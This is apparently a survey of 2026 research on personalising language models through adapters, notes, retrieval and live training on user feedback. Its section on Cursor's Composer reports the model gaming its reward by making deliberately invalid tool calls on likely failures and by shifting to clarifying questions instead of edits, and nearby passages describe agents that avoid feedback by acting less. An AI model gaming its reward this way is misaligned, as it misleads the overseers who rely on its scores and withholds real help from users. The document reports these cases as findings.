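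Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested the system on 15 simulated users, with about 600 events each. The task was to recall facts while they were valid and to decline to answer once they had expired. PCGrad, a continual-learning method that removes conflicts between updates, recalled 82% of valid facts but never declined to give an expired one.

| System | All five kinds of fact | Long-lasting facts | Revised facts | Very short-lived facts |
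|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | 42% | 60% | 41% | 13% |
| Retrieval with a trained memory manager | 55% | 38% | 54% | 77% |
| Fading adapter | 56% | 40% | 56% | 44% |

The fading adapter handled revised facts better than PCGrad, but overall it was no better than retrieval with a trained manager and a model of the same size. It was also weak on long-lasting facts, because storing a new fact resets the lifespan of both its columns, even if an older fact uses them too. A customer's shoe size could therefore fade as quickly as their travel plans. If the system chose columns at random, two facts would share at least one column 12% of the time, and a fact would have a 73% chance of being at least partly reset after ten more were stored.

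Giving long-lasting facts 32 columns of their own largely fixed this in a version that always chose the right columns for a fact. Recall of these facts while they were valid rose from 33% to 70%, but storage per user doubled to 22 megabytes.

Telling the retrieval system how long each fact would stay valid made a larger difference than storing the facts in the weights. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did this, the system's overall score rose to 64% with the small model and to 82% with a 122-billion-weight model.

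## Do weights remember a user better than notes or search?

An assistant that deals with the same customer for years has to remember several kinds of information, such as her shoe size, her preference for short answers, and the time a courier left her parcel with the wrong neighbour. The assistant's owner could train this information into an adapter, keep it in notes, or search her old conversations whenever she writes. Several studies from 2026 compare these options, but each leaves out at least one serious alternative.

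### Overnight training against repeated summaries

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model remembers a long project better from its weights or from summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens each, then three continuations of each conversation, each adding about 60,000 tokens of new work. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then answered 1,146 questions, all about the original conversations.

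For the compaction test, the program summarized the conversation to a sixth of its length and added the first continuation after the summary. It then summarized both together and added the next continuation, for three rounds in all. For the training test, Claude extracted about 920 facts from each conversation and its continuations, and wrote 20 short exchanges about each fact. The researchers trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on these roughly 18,000 exchanges. The model with the adapter then answered without any text about the project in its context window.

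| What the model had | Preferences | Lessons from mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Summary after three rounds, plus new work | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Adapter | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Full original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

The adapter retained more than the summaries did in all ten conversations. Summaries kept general preferences, such as "change only what I asked for", better than details such as a server address. Most of the loss came in the first round, which lowered accuracy to 43.2%.

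However, the study shows only that training beats repeated summarising. A memory file would have been a stronger baseline, and the researchers had already extracted 920 facts that could have made up most of one. At roughly 40 tokens each, these facts would take up about 37,000 tokens, less than the original conversation. The model could have read the whole list or searched it, but Dennis and colleagues tested neither.

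They also didn't test successive updates. After each continuation, they trained a new adapter on everything so far, and accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%. Training a new adapter each time avoids the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues found when they trained on one fact after another, but training takes longer with every conversation. Training on one conversation and its three continuations took 1.5 hours on an A100 data-centre processor and 8.2 hours on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

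The researchers used the test questions to choose how long to train. They saved the adapter after each of 12 passes through the data and reported results for the eighth version, which made the fewest errors. Later versions scored about the same, so this choice probably accounts for little of the 44-point lead over compaction. A bigger concern is that Claude wrote the conversations, the test questions and the training exchanges, and marked the answers. The training exchanges may therefore resemble the test questions more closely than they would a real user's questions.

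One of Dennis and colleagues' example lessons incorrectly states that Python's standard library has no `hmac.new()` function. The test rewarded the model for repeating claims from the conversation, whether or not they were true. A programmer could delete this lesson from a memory file, but not from the adapter.

In the study, stopping training when the average loss on the test answers was lowest would also have produced a worse adapter. That loss started rising after the third pass, which usually means a model is overfitting, but the share of wrong answers kept falling until the eighth. A few tokens to which the model gave almost no probability raised the average, often without making the answer wrong. The median loss followed the error rate almost exactly.

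### Style and facts need separate tests

A single accuracy score can hide that an adapter is good at one kind of memory and bad at another. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared per-user adapters against retrieval and scored style and facts separately. Most of the tests used Qwen3-4B.

The style test used stories by 50 real authors from WritingPrompts, a public collection of short fiction. Deng trained the adapter on an author's stories, while retrieval put passages from those stories in the prompt. Deng measured how much probability the model gave to the last 100 characters of stories held back from training. The score is the average log-probability per token, in nats (natural-log units).

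Compared with a model that had no history, the adapter gained 0.473 nats per token and retrieval gained 0.060. This makes a typical token about 1.6 times as probable with the adapter, but only 1.06 times as probable with retrieval. The adapter did better than retrieval for all 50 authors. Putting an author's full history in the prompt gained only 0.076 nats, so a better search would hardly have helped. This small model didn't pick up much of an author's style from examples in the prompt.

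Readers would notice the difference less than these figures suggest. In 750 blind comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the adapter's continuations 59.8% of the time, with ties counted as half. Amazon's Nova Premier slightly preferred those from retrieval. A separate test used a human judge, but the judge was Deng, who chose the adapter in 23 of 29 decided comparisons.

The gain also disappeared on another model. With the same training settings, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat retrieval by only 0.003 nats per token, which is indistinguishable from zero. Deng suggests that Llama's heavier training as an assistant may have made its style harder to change. But Llama also predicted the stories better before training, which left less to gain, and Deng had developed the settings for Qwen. Style training therefore needs to be tested on the base model that will be used.

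The test of facts used 50 invented users, each with a life story of about 3,000 characters. For each user, six questions were about facts in the story, and six were about plausible details that were not in it, such as a peanut allergy. The right answer to questions about these missing details was that the user had never mentioned them.

| System | Recalled a stated fact | Denied an unstated fact | Average |
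|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Retrieval, told to say no if the passages aren't relevant | 35.3% | 99.0% | 67.2% |
| Adapter | 56.3% | 8.7% | 32.5% |
| Adapter, told to say no if unsure | 42.0% | 53.3% | 47.7% |

Deng's main results table puts the adapter's recall higher, at 73.7%, or 70.7% with the instruction to say no. Deng doesn't explain the difference, but the lower figures are better supported. They appear in the detailed results, which Deng copied from the experiment's saved output, and the introduction also gives 56.3%. Deng also describes Llama's recall of 69.0% as better than Qwen's, which would be false if Qwen had scored 73.7%.

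The adapter almost never said that it didn't know something. Its training data contained only questions with answers, so it had no examples of replying "you haven't told me that". If a customer who never mentioned insoles asks the shop's assistant "Which insoles did I say I use?", an adapter trained this way will probably name a brand. The problem was worse on Llama, where the adapter said that the user hadn't mentioned the fact in only 3.0% of such cases, or 17.7% with the instruction.

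The instruction probably made the retrieval system say no too often, which would help explain both its 99.0% and its low recall. Missing passages can't explain the low recall, because a life story of 3,000 characters is about 750 tokens and the system fetched up to five passages of 256 tokens, enough to cover the whole story. A system that always said no would deny every unstated fact and average 50%. Retrieval still beat that average by 17 points, while the adapter fell slightly short of it even with the instruction.

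Deng also looked for the part of the adapter that causes the invented answers. With a newly trained set of adapters, switching off the changes to one kind of attention matrix in layers 21 to 35 raised correct denials from 40.3% to 73.3%, but cut recall of stated facts from 42.0% to 22.3%. Doing the same in layers 5 to 19 had almost no effect. The changes that help the adapter recall facts therefore also seem to cause the invented answers, so an owner can't simply remove those answers and keep the recall.

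Deng trained a small text classifier to send each question to either the adapter or retrieval based only on the question's wording, and this worked better than using either system alone. It may not work as well outside this test. The classifier could tell questions about stated facts from questions about unstated ones 89% of the time without seeing the user's history, so the wording of the test questions must have revealed which kind they were. A real customer who asks about insoles will use the same words whether or not she mentioned them before.

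The adapters did poorly on data from real shoppers. Deng trained a separate adapter for each of 50 people on a handful of their product reviews with star ratings, then had it predict the ratings of other reviews. The predictions were right 31.5% of the time, while always guessing five stars would have been right 59.5% of the time. In about a fifth of cases, the model didn't answer with a whole number from 1 to 5 as instructed, and sometimes wrote more review text instead.

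Deng reports that accuracy rose to 100% when the software limited the model's answers to the digits 1 to 5. That isn't credible for predicting people's star ratings, and the scoring may have counted any valid number as correct. On a second set of questions about the same users' ratings, the restricted model scored 60.0%, and different training methods raised the score to between 60.5% and 66.0%. These adapters learned little about the shoppers beyond the fact that most people give five stars.

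### Recall without reasoning

Users rarely ask for a stored fact in the same words they used to give it. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a user who has told an assistant her cardiologist's name and clinic. Later she says she is visiting her daughter in California and asks where to go for a heart check-up. To answer well, the assistant has to recall the clinic and notice that it may be too far away.

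Li trained a 1.2-billion-weight model from scratch, then trained a separate LoRA adapter on it for each of 20 invented users, with 34 facts per user. The adapters answered 99% of direct questions correctly but only 6% of indirect ones (7% on average over three runs). For 17 of the 20 users, the adapter did worse on indirect questions than the model with no training on that user.

This result depends heavily on the base model. When Li trained similar adapters on four Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions, accuracy on indirect questions rose by 9 to 22 percentage points. An adapter added to a good open-weight assistant should therefore help with indirect questions, though by less than its near-perfect direct recall suggests.

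Li's own method stores facts separately from the skill of using them. The model uses the last few tokens of the text to look up extra weights in a large table. Storing a fact changes about 16 rows, which the model reads only when the same few tokens recur. A single LoRA adapter, shared by all users, learns from other people's examples how to answer questions from a list of facts. With both parts, the model answered all direct questions and 44% of indirect ones, though its score on indirect questions averaged 41% over three runs.

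The table responds to exact wording, so a fact stored after "My favorite spice is" doesn't come up when a user says "I love the spice", unless the owner stores it under that wording too. Questions that combine two stored facts are harder still, such as asking where the user's doctor works when she has said that her doctor is Patel and that Patel works at Globex. The model answered such questions correctly only 12.9% of the time when the question didn't end in the same words as the second fact. The method also needs a base model that already has such a table, and no company had released one when Li did this work.

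Li concludes that this method beats retrieval once there are more than about 100 facts to search, but the comparison favours the table. Li made the search harder by adding facts about other users to the collection, up to a total of 1,000, while the table still held only the 34 facts about the user in question. A shop that stores each customer's notes separately wouldn't have to search through other customers' facts. When Li put 1,000 facts about one user in the table of a smaller model, the model gave the right answer first only 35% of the time.

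Li's most useful result for an owner came from keeping the facts in text. Li gave the shared adapter three retrieved facts instead of the table. It answered 54% of indirect questions with 34 facts to search and 47% with 1,000, both above the table's 44%. Here, training the weights taught the model how to use retrieved facts, a skill the owner can train once for all customers.

### An adapter with retrieval

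People's preferences and habits also change, so a system that combines an adapter with retrieval has to keep both up to date. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested such a system over five periods, using scientific abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 shoppers, both in date order. In each period after the first, training continued from the previous adapter, so the study tests successive updates.

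Their method trains on only 30% of each period's texts, chosen by a score:

score = (log p_base − log p_adapter) + α × log p_base

Here p_base is the probability that the original model gives to the user's text, averaged per token, and p_adapter is the same probability with the current adapter. The part in brackets is high for texts that the adapter hasn't learned to predict. The last part lowers the score of garbled text, which has a low probability under the original model. Kim and Kim set α to 1.

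Suppose log p_base is −2.5 for each of two reviews. For a review in the shopper's usual style, the adapter has already raised the log-probability to −2.0, so the score is −0.5 − 2.5 = −3.0. For a review in a new, much terser style, the adapter lowers it to −2.7, so the score is 0.2 − 2.5 = −2.3. The method ranks the terser review higher because it may show a change in how the shopper writes.

The system also keeps up to 50 past texts per user that the adapter still predicts badly. When it writes something new, it searches these texts for a good match. If it finds one, it calculates the next-token probabilities twice, with and without the retrieved text, and averages them. A token with a 40% probability in one calculation and 10% in the other ends up with 25%. Running the model twice for every token makes writing slower.

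The table shows how closely the output of a 4-billion-weight Gemma model matched what the user wrote, averaged over the last four periods. Each pair gives ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, then ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order. Both run from 0 to 1.

| System | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.301 / 0.147 | 0.302 / 0.125 |
| Retrieval alone | 0.299 / 0.158 | 0.275 / 0.123 |
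| Adapter trained on all texts so far | 0.300 / 0.146 | 0.309 / 0.123 |
| Adapter trained on selected texts | 0.324 / 0.155 | 0.313 / 0.125 |
| CAMA, an adapter with replay | 0.337 / 0.164 | 0.312 / 0.125 |
| SPRInG | 0.350 / 0.190 | 0.326 / 0.142 |

The adapter trained on all the texts got worse with each update. Its ROUGE-1 score on abstracts fell from 0.319 in the first of these periods to 0.282 in the last, below the 0.298 of a model with no personal data. SPRInG's score stayed at about 0.35.

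Choosing the right texts mattered less than training on fewer of them. Training on a random 30% of the texts scored 0.312 on both abstracts and reviews, against 0.324 and 0.313 for the chosen 30%. Replay did at least as well as selection on abstracts. Adding retrieval made the largest difference, although retrieval alone produced worse reviews than using no personal data. Ignoring weak matches helped on reviews but made no difference on abstracts, because a review of a tent isn't much help in writing one about headphones.

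Kim and Kim added retrieval to a model that already had an adapter, so their results don't show how well the same retrieval would have worked without the adapter. ROUGE scores also can't show whether a reader would recognise the author, since two people can use the same words about a product and sound quite different.

### Learning from notes alone

A system can also learn from its mistakes without changing its weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave a fixed model a store of lessons and had it handle requests from simulated bank customers. The model could search about 700 policy documents and had to leave the bank's database in exactly the right state. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, each time in a new conversation.

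After each attempt, the model wrote a short rule for handling a certain situation. In one version, it was told only whether the attempt had succeeded. In another, it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. In later attempts, the model could search these rules as well as the policy documents. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Document search only | Lessons from right-or-wrong verdicts | Lessons from corrections | Lessons written by the other model |
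|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, open-weight | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, lab-served | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral solved 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. Claude went from 26 to 48. Without lessons, neither model improved from one attempt to the next.

The last column shows that each model improved by reading lessons the other had written, and Mistral did better with Claude's lessons than with its own. Unlike an adapter, a file of lessons still works after its owner switches to another base model, and a small model can use lessons that a stronger one wrote.

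The experiment doesn't show that the lessons help with new problems. In the first round, the model could read lessons from earlier tasks in that round, yet it did no better than without any memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the tasks have little in common. The gains came from meeting the same situations again, which is common in customer service but isn't what people usually mean by acquiring a skill. Even with corrections, after Mistral solved a task, it failed the next attempt at that task about a third of the time.

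The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. They ran each version once and gave the model perfectly reliable feedback, whereas a shop's staff may disagree about the right answer. They also didn't compare the lessons with training the model on the same corrections, so we don't know which would have worked better.

### Could notes and long context be enough?

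A broader argument for leaving the weights alone is that a model with a long context window can keep all the details of a task available while it works. When it finishes, it can write a few short notes to load into every later conversation, and fuller documentation to search when needed. A day's work also provides very little data for training.

Notes can also last a long time. If the shop's assistant adds 300 tokens of notes a day, half of a one-million-token context window will hold more than four years of them. By then the shop will probably have a newer model, which can rewrite the old notes more concisely. Meanwhile all customers can keep sharing one set of weights.

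Current systems fall short of this partly because writing good notes is hard. The model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself would lack, and leave out everything else. It also has to ignore notes that don't apply, so that a customer's shoe size doesn't turn up in an answer about gift cards. Training could improve both abilities. A developer could have a model write notes after a task, give them to fresh copies working on related and unrelated tasks, and reward the model for short notes that improve the copies' results. Anyone with open weights could train their own model this way.

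The case for notes is strongest when the information fits in a few sentences. It is weaker for style, since the small model in Deng's study barely changed how it wrote even when given an author's full history. Long notes also help only if the model can use them. The small model in Chen and colleagues' study did far better with a short, correct description of a user than with the full history. Larger models should make better use of long histories, but many owners choose open-weight models because they can run a small one on their own hardware.

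None of these studies compares an adapter trained every night with a well-kept, searchable memory file for the same real users over several months. Until someone does, an owner has to choose between them separately for each kind of information.

### Where to keep what

| Information | Best place on current evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or changing facts, such as an address or a refund period | Notes or retrieval | The owner can correct them, and the model can see when nothing is on file |
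| Long records of orders and conversations | Retrieval | Summaries lose details, and an adapter may invent missing ones |
| A few standing preferences, such as short answers | Notes loaded every time | They take up little space, and the model follows them as soon as they are written |
| Lessons from corrected mistakes | Notes | Staff can remove false lessons, and a new model can use the rest |
| A writing style | An adapter | Examples in the prompt did little, but the gain depends on the base model |
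| The skill of answering from stored facts | One adapter shared by all customers | It improves indirect answers and needs no customer's private facts |

For the customer with the lost parcel, the shop would keep her shoe size and her preference for short answers in a note, and search her old conversations to find the courier's mistake. It could train one adapter on its best staff replies to teach the assistant their tone and give it practice using customer notes. The training should include many questions that the notes don't answer, so that the assistant also learns to say when it doesn't know.

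## Can a model learn from corrections while it is being used?

People often correct an assistant without meaning to train it, and online adaptation can use these corrections as training data. For example, a customer might ask the same question twice, or an employee might tell the assistant to check the order date first.

### Scores and hints

A user's reaction to an answer can supply a score, a hint or both. A score rates the answer. If a customer repeats her question, the first answer probably failed, and if she thanks the assistant and moves on, it probably worked. A hint is information about what should change, such as "You should have checked the order date." That gives the model much more information than a bad score does, but most messages contain nothing so specific.

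Reinforcement learning needs only the scores, so nobody has to write the correct answers. It makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

In simulated training, the model usually answers each question several times so that the training program can compare the scores. Suppose six of eight answers about a refund are right and score +1, while two are wrong and score −1. The average score is 0.5, and training weights each answer by its distance from that average. It makes each right answer more likely with a weight of 0.5 and each wrong one less likely with a weight of 1.5. A real customer sees only one answer, so there are no other scores to compare it with.

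### OpenClaw-RL

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that works with files and tools on its user's computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the assistant's model during normal use. Separate programs serve the model, judge its answers and train it, so the user never waits for an update.

1. The assistant sends the user's request to a server, which runs the model and returns an answer.
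2. The user replies, or a tool the model called returns a result. A judge model reads this next to the answer and gives a score of +1, −1 or, if the reaction is unclear, 0.
3. If the reaction contains a usable correction, the judge also writes up to three candidate hints of one to three sentences each.
4. The model reads the request again with a hint added and recalculates the probabilities for the answer it already gave. With the hint it serves as the teacher, and without it as the student, as in on-policy context distillation.
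5. After every 16 scored or hinted answers, the training program updates the weights and sends them to the server.

A poor hint can make the teacher's output very different from anything the model would normally write, which makes training unstable. The system therefore picks the hint that least changes the set of the student's four most likely tokens at each position.

The training loss is the sum of a score part and a hint part, with equal weight:

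L = L_score + L_hint

Before some limits on the size of each change, the two parts at one position in the answer are

L_score = −r × ρ(written token)

L_hint = −Σ A(v) × ρ(v)

Here r is the score, and ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The sum covers the student's four most likely tokens v. A(v) is the student's probability for v, divided by the total for those four tokens, multiplied by ln(teacher's probability / student's probability). The program limits this logarithm to between −1 and 1.

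Suppose the shoe shop's assistant tells a customer who ordered on 10 June that she can return her boots "within 30 days". An employee replies that the order came after the change and that the assistant should have checked the date. The judge gives −1 and writes the hint "Check the order date. Orders from 1 June have 14 days." To keep the numbers simple, assume that only two tokens can follow "within".

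| Next token | Student | Teacher | Logarithm, then capped | Push from the hint | Push from the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 5% | −2.64, −1 | −0.70 | −1 | −1.70 |
| 14 | 30% | 95% | 1.15, 1 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |

A positive total raises the token's probability, and a negative one lowers it. The score also lowers the probability of "You", "can" and every other word of the answer, because it applies to the whole answer. The hint hardly affects those words, since the teacher would have written them too, so the correction falls mostly on the number.

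A further limit stops training from pushing a token's probability any further once it has fallen by 20% or risen by 28% from its old value. Here training stops pushing 30 down at 56% and stops pushing 14 up at about 38%. One correction will therefore normally leave the old answer more likely than the new one, and the shop would have to correct the same mistake several times.

### Three simulated users

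Wang and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-4B, while a larger model played three users working on school mathematics problems. A student wanted solutions without bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted marking comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!" The users' opening messages never mentioned these preferences. The researchers counted training as successful when the model's first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row.

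The table gives the average number of sessions this took. Mem0 and Cognee are memory tools that leave the weights alone.

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly helped, because few reactions contain a hint but most can be scored. Training was faster than the memory tools only when the three users shared a model. The advantage disappeared when each user had a separate model, the setup closest to a personal assistant. The student's model needed 19.2 sessions, compared with 13.4 for Mem0.

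Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing a model helps because the three preferences are related. A simpler explanation is that a shared model gets about three times as many reactions in the same number of sessions per user, so it reaches its next update sooner. The preferences also didn't conflict, because the model could tell from the request whether it was solving, marking or commenting. Two people who want the same task done in different ways would be a harder test.

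The memory tools also did worse than they should have. A user could put the sentence "Write in plain prose without bold text or lists" in a memory file on the first day. If a tool takes 13 sessions to get the same result, either it writes poor notes or the small model doesn't follow them. Training this 4-billion-weight model took eight data-centre processors, four of them just for the weight updates.

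### Learning from real conversations

Each simulated user had one fixed wish and always said when they were unhappy, whereas real users change the subject or leave. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used about 14,000 conversations between real users and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4.

Their method needs no judge, because it uses the user's next message as the hint. For each token of the logged answer, it compares the model's probability before and after it reads that message:

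signal = ln( probability with the next message / probability without it )

In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, and the model writes "YES, water is wet." The user objects that they asked for only YES or NO. Suppose the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 60% to 3% once the model has read this objection. The training signal for the comma is then ln(0.03/0.60), about −3, so training makes the comma less likely. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

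Training on these conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with another model's, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its scores did not fall on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and programming questions.

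These conversations came from a collection that keeps only the roughly 3% in which users complained, asked for a correction or gave similar feedback. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard questions. An owner should therefore select conversations with real feedback before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers did much worse. It halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score, partly because users had complained about many of those answers.

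Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models for single users, but these users were simulated. With a user who liked short, casual explanations, judges preferred the trained model's answers more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new ones. A model can evidently learn a style from the feedback one person could give in a few weeks, at least if that person reacts to every answer.

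### Cursor's real-time training

The largest trial with real users comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from programmers' work with the current version, turns their reactions into scores and updates all the model's weights. It then runs a set of coding tests and releases the new version if nothing has become much worse.

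Cursor measured the effect by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the trained version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and answers arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are small, but they were measured on real work instead of a benchmark. The next version, Composer 2, started from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, according to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor researcher Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company uses real-time training alongside simulated training.

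He also called the real-time part "pretty inefficient". The model can attempt a simulated task 16 or even 128 times, but it gets only one attempt with a user. A single reaction is also a noisy measure of quality, so each update needs a very large batch of them. And the model has to be good before real-time training starts, because people won't use a bad one or give it feedback. Cursor therefore teaches the main skills in simulation and uses live reactions to refine them.

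A later version also uses hints. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. One such error among hundreds of successful steps barely affects the final score, so the training program inserts a list of the available tools just before the error and trains the model to match what it would have done with the list. Cursor describes this method as part of its large training run, so it isn't evidence that users' own corrections work as hints on that scale.

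### How the model gamed its reward

Composer twice learned to improve its score without helping users. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model had called a tool in an invalid way, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a useful edit scores +1 and a bad one −1, and the model has a 30% chance of getting a task right. An attempt with valid calls then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a discarded attempt carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and scoring them as failures.

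The second problem was harder to notice. Part of the score depended on the edits the model made, so the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, and it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This looked reasonable, because programmers often want such questions. But the reward gave the model no incentive to go back to editing, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor spotted the fall in its monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate stabilised.

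Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, since real users notice when the work isn't done. But in the second case, the scores didn't reveal the problem, and Cursor found it because it also tracked how often the model edited code. A shop could face the same problem if its assistant learned to answer every difficult refund question with "Could you tell me more about your order?" The shop should track how many questions the assistant resolves as well as how many customers complain.

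An assistant that offers help without being asked can go wrong in the same way. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an agent that runs on the user's own device and learns from whether the user accepts its suggestions. If it learned only from those reactions, it could avoid rejection by making fewer suggestions, and would then get less feedback. Coco therefore also counts silence as a mistake when the user's later actions suggest that help would have been useful.

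### Thanks for a wrong answer

A user's reaction is unreliable when the user doesn't know whether the answer is right. A customer who ordered boots on 10 June and is wrongly told that she has 30 days to return them will probably say thank you, because she doesn't know the rule and likes the wrong answer better than the right one. The judge in OpenClaw-RL has instructions to count thanks as success, so it would reward the mistake.

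*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how much such errors matter when a model trains on its own work every night. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights handled 30 shopping requests a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, a judge chose the attempts that seemed successful, and the program trained a LoRA adapter on them. The model's score, its average out of 100 on 50 separate shopping tasks, was about 13 before any training.

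| Who chose the training examples | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's true result | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 19 | 5 after a year, in a separate experiment |
| A separate reader of users' reactions | Two runs at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 | Not tested |
| An improved reader that first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict | Four runs at 53–60, one at 0 | The same four at 9–22 on day 60 |

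Three runs with the first reader collapsed after one night. In each, the reader had accepted one to three failed attempts because the simulated customer, before leaving, had warmly thanked the assistant for trying. The model then learned to stop buying anything, and its further failures became training data. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failed attempts in their training data had much lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81).

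The improved reader let far fewer of these mistakes through, but four runs that had done well for two weeks still declined. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of new examples. The nightly training repeated recent ones, so the model kept training on much the same material. Being strict about feedback therefore has a drawback, because it leaves the model less to learn from.

In a second experiment, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders but couldn't see the company's database. The reader classified their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failed ones where the customer had thanked the agent. A better reader wouldn't fix this, because the customers didn't know that the change hadn't gone through. For refunds, the shop should take its corrections from staff who know the rule, or check each answer against the order system.

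These runs used a very small model, which in the shop mostly learned just to complete a purchase. A larger model might still work despite a few bad examples, but customers who can't see the result would be a problem for a model of any size.

### How much feedback one owner has

Cursor owns Composer and trains it as one shared model on the reactions of all its users. A programmer who corrects Composer improves the company's next version, but can't keep or direct that improvement. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to a firm training its own model.

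A single firm has far less feedback than Cursor, which uses several billion tokens in five hours. If the shop has 200 conversations a day of 1,000 tokens each, it would take about 14 years to collect one billion. For its earlier autocomplete model, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, Cursor had more than 400 million requests a day to learn from.

Even with that much data, the improvement can be narrow. Cursor trained its autocomplete model on accepted and rejected suggestions, and the new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mainly learned to leave out suggestions that people would reject, which is useful but different from learning to write better code.

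A small owner would also struggle to tell whether an update had worked. Suppose 10% of the shop's conversations end in a dissatisfied reply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% reduction like Cursor's, from 10% to 9.7%, the shop would need about 155,000 conversations with each version, which would take more than four years. If an update halved the rate of dissatisfied replies, the shop would need only about 430 conversations with each version, which would take just over four days. A single owner should therefore use live feedback for large, obvious faults and for matters of style.

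### More attempts from each correction

An owner can't get more feedback from the same users, but the model can practise more on each task. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) save the files as they were before the model started. After the user reacts to the result, the model makes seven more attempts in separate copies of those files while the computer is idle. The unmodified base model writes a checklist from the real attempt and the user's reaction, then scores the new attempts against it. Training compares the seven scores with one another, which would be impossible with a single live answer.

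The base model's scores are often too generous. This does no harm if it overrates every attempt equally, because only the differences count. Tan and colleagues prove that extra attempts lead to a better choice, on average, when

(expected best score of several attempts) − (expected score of one) > 2ε

where ε is the largest scoring error after removing the shared part. If one attempt deserves 0.5 on average and the best of seven deserves 0.7, the method can tolerate errors of just under 0.1.

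The test used a small Gemma 4 model on 1,800 AI research tasks and 2,000 office tasks, and a simulated user reacted once per task. The first and third columns give the average gain over the unmodified model during these tasks. The other columns give scores out of 100 on new tasks afterwards.

| Method | Research, gain during use | Research, new tasks | Office, gain during use | Office, new tasks |
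|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill, which writes reusable instructions | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE, which retrieves earlier successes | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| Training on the one real attempt | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Training on seven extra attempts | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

The extra attempts helped in both settings and left the model's general abilities unchanged. On research tasks, the model trained with extra attempts did nearly as well after 500 reactions as the one trained on single attempts did after all 1,800. A shop whose staff make ten corrections a day would collect 500 in about seven weeks. On new office tasks, however, retrieving earlier successes came within about a point of the best result without changing any weights.

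The simulated user was also more helpful than most real users, because it checked every result against a hidden list of requirements and returned a precise score with comments. When Tan and colleagues removed half of the reactions or made up to 80% of them misleading, the trained model still beat the unmodified one, but they ran these tests for only 20 training steps.

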